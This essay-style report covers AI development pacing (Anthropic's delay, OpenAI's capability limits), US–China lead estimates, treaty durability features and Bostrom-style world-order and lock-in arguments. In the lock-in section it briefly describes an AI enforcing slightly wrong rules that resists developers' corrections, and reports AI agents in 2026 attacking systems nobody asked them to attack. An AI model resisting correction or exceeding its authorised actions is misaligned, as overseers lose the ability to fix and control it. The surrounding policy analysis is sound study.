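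The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. This is weak evidence that restraint costs companies little, because index funds had to buy the shares on the same day.

Stopping for six weeks would offset only part of the recent acceleration in AI development. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over a year as it had the year before.

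Another Anthropic promise could matter more in the long run: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60–90 days on every frontier company. If each model helped to build the next in 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by only 16%. If AI could build its successor in 10 days, the same wait would more than double the cycle. A 60-day wait would limit AI to about six generations a year, however capable it became.

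This assumes that a company can't make much progress with its older models while it waits. Safety research is also exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Many experiments that make a system more reliable also make it more capable, so even an honest company would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research.

Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before both training and release, submit to independent tests and let evaluators in. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, and stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels until their safeguards had improved. This last rule would restore something like the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but would also apply to its American rivals.

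### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which was one reason it wanted every company to follow the same rules.

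OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text. But UA.News notes that companies calculate it differently, as Pachocki has acknowledged. It can also miss dangerous abilities that a model gains from later training or access to tools, so a company might stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable.

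OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested an agreed limit on the yearly growth of frontier capability, backed by an international authority that could inspect companies. The 2026 proposal is more specific about what to measure, but it leaves out who would enforce the limits and what would happen to a company that broke them.

### Would restraint hand China the lead?

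The usual objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an estimate that Chinese developers were about 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

The longer figure comes mostly from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of it through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese companies can also copy published methods, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, or steal secrets.

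If American companies waited another six months to release new models, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it. But the delays would do little to reduce the risks inside American companies, because those companies would keep building more powerful systems.

Limiting the computing power that American companies use to advance AI would shorten their lead. The loss would be small relative to the cut, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If 16 times as much computing power adds 13 months to the lead, each halving shortens it by about 3.25 months. The table extends the estimate at that rate. The result depends on whether following the leader saves China a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the gap.

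| Share of computing power the US still uses to advance AI | Lead if following saves China 6.5 months | Lead if following halves the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | None | 3.25 months |

So the United States could probably slow down considerably without losing its lead, but only up to a point. If it stopped completely, Chinese companies might reach the current American level in 7 to 13 months, since they could still learn from models already released. Gan's example of a leader that stops alone gives a similar figure, about a year. By either estimate, the United States would have trouble getting the extra year or two that Amodei wants just by stopping alone.

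These figures are uncertain. There is little direct evidence on how much distillation helps, and the comparison dates models by public release, although American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for this. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, which would weaken China's position further, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese companies are closest to American ones in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

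The estimate is also about countries, whereas Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competing companies. An American company that slows down can lose its lead to another within a few months, even if China is far behind. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a company can delay briefly without losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, yet in September Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* still described Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominated the frontier. Nobody has tested a year-long delay.

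### Regulatory capture or a Cold War tactic?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's six-week delay meets that challenge in small part.

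Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about the danger. This is plausible, since many of them worried about AI long before they could profit from it. But sincere people can still propose rules that suit their company. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, offers a better reply. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and largely distrust the industry.

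The content of the proposals is probably the best evidence. Rules that apply only to the most capable systems burden the leading companies most and spare small ones. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with federal rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite. However, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. One point in question was whether federal rules would override state laws.

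Chinese critics object that pacing is a way to hold their country back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. Some Western commentators had already made a similar point. The Decoder's headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* refers to his June essay, which called for mandatory testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models.

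The charge is partly right. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, so a longer lead would give them more time for safety. The export controls therefore serve a purpose in his plan besides winning the race. Chinese leaders have little reason to find this reassuring, because they would have to accept being behind while the Americans decide how to use the time.

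Amodei also wants the two governments to coordinate on safety, and in September they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't weaken either side's position. A joint limit would be harder to negotiate, because China would have to believe it was better off inside the agreement than racing to catch up, and the chip controls make that less likely.

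## What features help a rule or treaty survive?

A company can drop a promise as soon as its board agrees, but states that sign a treaty usually decide in advance how long it will last, how a member may leave, who will check compliance and what will happen to a member that cheats. Researchers have studied how states make these choices and how often members leave.

### Fixed terms

A treaty that needs regular renewal has to survive every vote. If members vote every five years and each vote has a 90% chance of passing, the treaty has a 35% chance of surviving ten votes, or 50 years. Each vote would need about a 99% chance of passing for the treaty to have a 90% chance of lasting that long.

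Yet most agreements have a fixed term. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have a fixed term, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter of her 2016 book.

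Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make cooperation last longer when the future is uncertain. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares. Many African producers expected to grow, so they could accept quotas for a few years that they would have rejected as permanent. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. A country unhappy with its quota could wait for the next negotiation instead of leaving.

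This benefit can outweigh the risk that a renewal vote fails. Suppose a permanent treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing each year because its terms are out of date and members leave. Its chance of lasting 50 years is 22%. If renegotiating every five years reduces the yearly risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to 27% if each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, and to 47% if each has a 95% chance. But if the permanent treaty's yearly risk were only 2%, its chance of lasting 50 years would be 36%, which is higher than the 27% it would have with renewals that pass 90% of the time.

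Koremenos's data show that states choose fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain, but they don't show that fixed-term agreements outlast permanent ones. Her earlier model, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), also implies that renegotiation is less useful when members can't tell how well an agreement is working. This is a common problem with weapons treaties, because nobody can observe the wars they prevented. Gaps between agreements are also more dangerous for weapons than for coffee, where prices may fall if producers fail to agree. When New START expired without a successor, the two largest nuclear arsenals lost their limits.

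### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) first gave it a fixed term and later made it permanent. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent from the start. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how this would affect their security and their nuclear industries. The negotiators compromised on an initial term of 25 years, beginning in 1970, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend it.

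In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. In return, countries without nuclear weapons received stronger reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. These countries could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, while others could delay fulfilling the promises. The test ban has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist.

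The reviews have gone badly since, failing in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference ended without consensus in May 2025. At the conference, negotiators cut the draft from 13 pages to eight and still couldn't agree. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on criticising Iran's nuclear programme, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement to strengthen the review process.

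The NPT is still in force because a failed review doesn't end it. If members had needed consensus every five years to renew it, it would have expired in 2005. Delegates might have compromised more readily if the treaty had been at stake, but any one of them could also have used the threat of expiry to demand concessions. A treaty's survival therefore depends heavily on what happens when members can't agree. A scheduled review lets them reconsider the treaty without putting its existence to a vote.

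Survival by default can also hide a treaty's decline. Do Hung Viet, president of the NPT review conference, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) finds that members strongly support the treaty in speeches but follow through weakly. The next review is in 2031, and members can't use it to adapt the treaty if they keep requiring consensus and failing to reach it.

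### Withdrawal

About 70% of the agreements in Koremenos's sample let members withdraw. Another 2016 chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside some obligations temporarily without leaving. Only 13 of the 234 agreements have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no fixed term.

Countries seldom use their right to leave a treaty. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from treaties with three or more parties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods examined, withdrawals were 0.5–1.3% of all ratifications up to that time, so a country's chance of leaving a given treaty was roughly 0.1–0.3% a year. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member. The share was 14% among treaties concluded in the first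 five years after the war, which had had longer to become outdated.

These figures measure membership rather than protection. Some withdrawals were harmless because the country was replacing an old treaty with a revised one. A country can also stay in a treaty and violate it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. Helfer also left out treaties between two countries, where withdrawals are much more common and any withdrawal ends the agreement.

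States are more willing to join a treaty, and may accept stricter obligations, if they can leave when things go badly. But they have less reason to invest in complying if their partners may soon leave. Forbidding withdrawal doesn't solve this problem, because governments can leave anyway. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. It returned the next year, and the UN treated its departure as a temporary absence.

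A withdrawal clause can also give other members a warning they would not get if a country cheated in secret. The NPT requires a withdrawing country to give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, but each country judges for itself whether such events have occurred. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day's notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

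The warning was of little use because members hadn't agreed how to respond to one, and the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal. Governments have since proposed that a country leaving the NPT should have to give up nuclear equipment it obtained as a member, but the members have never agreed to this. They also haven't settled whether North Korea left, and the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) still lists it among the treaty's 191 parties.

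North Korea's departure didn't lead to a mass withdrawal. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that international organisations usually survive losing one member, but that losing several can be fatal.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause gives a member under pressure an alternative to leaving permanently. In *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model trade agreements in which a country can temporarily break its obligations if it accepts an agreed penalty. They find that such agreements are easier to reach and more durable.

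The price of an exemption has to be neither too low nor too high. Suppose following a rule normally costs a country 2 a year more than breaking it, but 10 more in a crisis, and that future membership is worth 6 to the country. Without an escape clause, it leaves in the crisis. If it can buy an exemption for 4, it follows the rule in normal years, pays in the crisis and remains a member. It would buy an exemption every year if the price were 1, and would leave in the crisis if the price were 7.

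Temporary exemptions suit trade agreements better than weapons treaties. A country can remove an emergency tariff when the crisis ends, but it can't undo a pathogen's escape or make its engineers forget what they learned while developing a weapon.

### Permanent inspectors

Permanent inspectors can keep records, train successors and begin work without waiting for members to negotiate a new team. The bodies that oversee nuclear, chemical and biological agreements differ enormously in size. These are approximate figures for the mid-2020s.

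| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 2,500 | More than €400 million | Yes |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 500 | €80 million | Yes |
| Support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention | 4 | €2 million, including members' meetings | No |

The IAEA spends only a little more than a third of its regular budget on checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It also promotes nuclear safety, power and medicine. But its spending on checks is still many times the whole budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit mostly organises meetings and collects countries' reports about themselves.

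The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet it has outlived many better-funded agreements. A treaty can therefore remain in force without inspectors, but its members need them to know whether it is working. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that states refuse inspections mainly because they fear exposing military secrets, and more money or staff wouldn't remove that fear.

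None of these bodies has an independent income. Members pay most of the costs through yearly dues, and a government that dislikes an inspection can pay late or not at all. An endowment would be harder to cut. A fee on the inspected industry would also provide steady money, but it would give the inspectors a reason to want that industry to grow.

### Automatic penalties

Penalties deter cheating only if potential cheats expect to suffer them. Suppose a country would gain 10 from a violation and lose 30 from the penalty, and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the violation. If the penalty is automatic, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to deter the country. If other countries must first vote for the penalty, and the vote passes only half the time, the expected loss falls to 7.5, which is less than the gain from cheating.

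Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements in Koremenos's sample contain formal penalties, but far fewer of the security agreements do. The coffee agreements spelled out penalties, while the NPT has none. Koremenos (2014) suggests that negotiators sometimes leave penalties out deliberately and rely on informal punishment instead. Informal punishment lets powerful states respond flexibly, but also protect their friends. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto a response.

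Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the dispute over Iran's compliance continued into the 2026 NPT review.

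Automatic penalties take effect without a vote, but governments still have to enforce them. Governments are more likely to do so if enforcement benefits them, as Barrett argues it did with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Automatic penalties also make false accusations more dangerous, so they work best when violations are easy to prove.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

A country can promise restraint on the condition that its rivals promise it too, which reduces the risk of holding back alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country that makes this offer gets 1 if its rival refuses, because both keep racing. If the rival accepts and both keep their word, each gets 3. Making the offer is therefore never worse than not making it, although both sides still need a way to detect cheating.

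A treaty's conditions for taking effect can be too strict when many countries are involved. The 1996 nuclear test ban takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, there would be about a 10% chance that all 44 would. If any 40 of them were enough, the chance would be about 93%. But the looser rule would let up to four countries stay out, and a ban without the United States or China might achieve little.

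Strict conditions can also make an agreement fragile once it is in force. Suppose ten countries agree to restrain themselves only while all ten take part. If each has a 1% chance of leaving per year, the agreement has a 37% chance of lasting ten years. It would be safer to release members only when a rival that could seriously threaten them leaves or cheats.

### Rules for a changing technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. While it is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and armies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Patashnik found that investments can protect a reform by giving people a reason to defend it, and in Collingridge's dilemma they protect the technology in the same way.

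Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct instead of relying on predictions. For a treaty, this suggests combining a permanent goal with details that members can change easily. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without separate ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

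Members need to update a rule more often when the technology changes faster. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power developers may use to train an AI system, and better algorithms every year halve the computing power needed for a given capability. After five years without an update, developers could train a system that would have required 32 times the cap when the treaty began. With yearly updates, the cap would be too loose by a factor of two at most.

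Negotiators could instead make the cap halve automatically each year unless members voted to stop it. If members failed to agree, the protection would then stay roughly constant instead of eroding. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the cap would become stricter than anyone intended, and members might leave. A country might also refuse to join if it feared that rivals would block any later attempt to loosen the cap. Members would therefore need a workable way to loosen it when the evidence supported doing so, as American officials loosened the rules on combining DNA.

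## Could a gain be made permanent, and at what cost?

Well-designed treaties fail less often, but even a safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the causes of failure, such as putting a single authority in charge of the world or having advanced AI preserve and enforce the rules. Others would develop technology that protects people whether or not anyone shows restraint. Gains also may not need to be permanent, provided people repair each lapse before it causes irreversible harm.

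### A single authority

Rivals race partly because nobody can make them all stop. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This power could defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people follow because everyone else favours those who do. It might leave people free to run most of their own affairs.

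Any singleton could solve coordination problems. In the earlier example of two rival states, racing alone is worth 5 and shared restraint is worth 3, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for racing would make each state hold back whatever the other did. Today states must agree on such penalties and can refuse to apply them, but a singleton could impose them.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a reason people might need this much control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck, not careful policy.

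If physicists in the 1930s had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Nor could they have confiscated all the world's metal and glass. The very few people who want to destroy a city would have been able to do it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom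 defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

| Vulnerability | Example | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
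| Type 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | A few people want mass destruction | Preventive policing |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike can destroy all the enemy's weapons | Each power fears that the other will strike first | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Global warming is several times worse | Millions of people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global governance that makes every state regulate them |
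| Type 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Even people who cooperate misjudge the danger | More caution, if everyone shares it |

Preventive policing would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and can't be deterred. That is more than 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, using a technology so destructive that a single success would devastate civilisation, the police would have to stop every attempt.

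| Attempts that police stop | Expected successes | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the willing attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, which has about a 7.5% chance.

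Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI flags suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police or a drone to investigate. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. It would have to exist before the dangerous discovery, since a blogger could spread the method within days. A government could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but a later government might use it more widely. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, and admits that nobody knows how well this would work.

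Bostrom doesn't conclude that global surveillance or a singleton would be good overall. A commenter on the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss this, and points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if certain extremely dangerous technologies appear.

### Lasting totalitarianism

A power strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also prevent its own removal. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders replaced them.

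Caplan concludes that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can keep producing loyal successors. In an extract published by Econlib (2005), he argues that freer countries make this difficult. If the state lets future leaders learn from those countries, they may lose faith in the system, but if it isolates them, it falls dangerously far behind. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves succession as the main technological one.

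In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He acknowledges that this involves guesswork. The estimate covers every route to such a government, so it doesn't measure how much risk creating a world government for safety would add. If that government raised the chance of permanent tyranny by five percentage points, total existential risk would fall if it also lowered the chance of extinction by eight points, but rise if it lowered it by only three.

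### Would a world government stay competent?

A world government could also fail without becoming a tyranny. According to Bostrom, the damage from a badly run ordinary state is limited because its people can emigrate, better-run rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to the success of other countries. None of this would help under a singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, by the law professor Ilya Somin, adds that voters already know too little about national politics and would find a world government even harder to judge.

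The economist Robin Hanson, who discussed Bostrom's paper in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, has argued elsewhere that large organisations tend to decay as they age. Competitors normally replace them, but a decaying world government would have no competitors to replace it. He also worries that such a government could adopt a ruinous policy for everyone.

Hanson's objection is persuasive for mistakes that other governments could help repair, such as bad economic policy or cultural stagnation, but Bostrom's argument is stronger for mistakes that could kill everyone, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose that any government has a 1% chance per century of adopting a ruinous policy. A single world government would have a 37% chance of avoiding one for ten thousand years. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them adopt one in the same century is practically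 zero, so the unaffected governments could help the others recover. But if one government's mistake could kill everyone, having ten governments raises the risk from 1% to almost 10% per century.

Global control could stop defection, but it would also leave several familiar causes of failure in place. An industry could still capture the single global regulator. A surveillance agency that prevented every attack for a century would employ people who had never seen one, and they might become as careless as NASA's managers did after many safe flights.

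Creating a singleton would be dangerous too. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to accept international control of nuclear technology, even though only the United States had nuclear bombs. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very harmful where other powers can resist. A singleton might also emerge without anyone planning it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, an unfinished note from the research group Forethought, considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work, could become a world government in practice.

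### Rules that AI enforces

People forget and reinterpret rules, and eventually they die. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could avoid these problems. It could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values and run an institution that pursued them for millions of years or more, if the world's main powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

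The philosopher Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes how a dominant power could use this method to preserve a constitution:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal.
2. Give it enough power to do so, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AI in several places.
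4. Regularly reactivate an original copy to check that the working systems still have the same goals, since they may change as they learn.

Two countries could protect a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty's terms. Neither could then cheat without first replacing its own armed forces, and the treaty wouldn't depend on anyone remembering why it existed.

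Keeping multiple copies makes this kind of memory very durable. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and the system compares the copies annually and restores any that differ from the majority. The system then loses the original only if most copies become corrupted in the same year.

| Number of copies | Yearly chance of losing the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
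| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

This assumes that the copies fail independently, but an attacker who understood the system might corrupt them all at once. Developers also can't reliably carry out the first step. In 2026, for example, AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Holden Karnofsky has written about societies that might stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he wrote that lock-in was among the weakest parts of his argument, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since made the case in much more detail, but nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years.

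### How the same methods preserve mistakes

The copying process protects whatever is in the original, including its errors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals didn't include the Novichok nerve agents until 2019. An AI that enforced the original lists forever would have made that omission permanent. Worse, if developers gave the AI a slightly wrong version of the rules, it would resist their corrections for the same reason it resisted anyone else's changes.

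The error could also be moral. The US Constitution originally required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Later generations abolished slavery, but they might not have been able to if the founders had locked in their own views.

MacAskill describes several other technologies that could stop people from correcting mistakes. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the government, police and army with copies of himself, which would have solved Caplan's problem of succession. A later regime might design its citizens, most of whom could be digital, to support it, and it would then need no surveillance because nobody would want to rebel. Even a democracy could slow its moral progress by choosing its children's values, if that progress depends partly on new generations seeing things differently.

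A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. Its rulers could use ten secure years to arrange another twenty, then use those to arrange another forty, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If they had a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, they would have a 35% chance of lasting more than ten thousand years. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each stage, they would have an 81% chance of ruling forever. The total risk of failure then stays finite, as in Ord's existential security, but here that protects the rulers.

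MacAskill thinks events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, and that most of this will come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgment and depends heavily on his expectation that AGI will arrive soon and speed up technological progress enormously.

Whether a locked rule is better than one people can amend depends on how bad a temporary failure would be. Suppose a new rule has an 80% chance of being sound. If people lock it in, it stays sound or faulty forever. If they can amend it, they have a 90% chance each century of fixing a faulty rule and a 5% chance of spoiling a sound one. In the long run, the amendable rule will be sound about 95% of the time, so it is better if people can recover from centuries with a faulty rule. But if a single such century is fatal, people have a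 6% chance of surviving fifty centuries with the amendable rule, compared with 80% with the locked one.

MacAskill notes that countries might want AI-enforced treaties that don't last indefinitely. For example, two rivals could make a limit on weapons unbreakable for twenty years and then let it expire unless both renewed it. This would prevent cheating during the term and still let the rivals correct mistakes in it later. But they could also start racing again when it ended, as the United States and Russia became free to do when New START expired.

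### Technology that favours defence

Global control and AI enforcement both try to stop people from using dangerous technology. Another option is to reduce the danger if they do. Bostrom calls for differential technological development, which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding protective ones. This could help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the protective technologies might arrive before they are needed.

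Some choices are fairly easy. Bostrom advises against working on laser methods of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He favours better detection of disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. Other technologies are harder to classify. A missile shield protects the country that has it, but it could let that country attack without fearing retaliation, which would bring the world closer to Bostrom's example of a safe first strike.

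Cleaning indoor air is a good test because it protects people without threatening anyone. Many diseases spread when people breathe in particles that an infected person has breathed out. Filters remove these particles, and ultraviolet light can kill the microbes in them. Neither depends on identifying the pathogen, so both could work against a new virus on the first day of an outbreak, whether it came from an animal, an accident or an attack.

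Suppose that 80% of infections happen through the air in shared buildings, and that cleaning the air there prevents five-sixths of them. The table shows how many people each infected person would then infect on average. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1.

| Without cleaner air | Half of shared buildings treated | All shared buildings treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
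| 12 | 8 | 4 |

In this example, clean air alone would stop a moderately contagious disease only if nearly every shared building had it. It wouldn't stop a disease as contagious as measles, but it would slow the spread, so fewer people would need to be protected by vaccines and isolation.

Ultraviolet lamps have had mixed results in schools. In the late 1930s, William and Mildred Wells installed them in schools near Philadelphia, and during a measles epidemic in 1941 far fewer children caught the disease in the classrooms with lamps. Some later school trials found little benefit, probably in part because children also infected one another outside the classroom, such as on school buses. Newer far-UVC lamps, which use a shorter wavelength, appear safer for skin and eyes, so they could treat the air around people directly, but researchers have less evidence about the effects of many years of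 exposure.

An attacker could also choose a pathogen that spreads through touch, food or close contact at home, and the equipment needs maintenance. Interest in ultraviolet lamps declined after antibiotics and vaccines made people less afraid of infections, and a building owner could neglect a modern system for the same reason. Defensive technology makes safety depend less on restraint, but people must still remember the threat and pay for upkeep. However, they can replace a neglected filter much more easily than they can remove a world government.

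Bostrom doesn't expect protective technology to be enough on its own. For some dangers, attackers might keep their advantage however far technology advances. Nobody has found a way to protect a city against a nuclear explosion, for example, and there may not be one.

Making a gain permanent could also do harm. MacAskill points out that if defence became permanently easier than attack, whoever held territory or resources at that point could keep them indefinitely. His example is distant star systems, which their first settlers could hold forever. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage because attackers eventually found better weapons, but attackers might no longer be able to do so once there was little left to invent. Clean air doesn't carry this risk because it protects people without helping anyone hold territory.

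### Repair without a final victory

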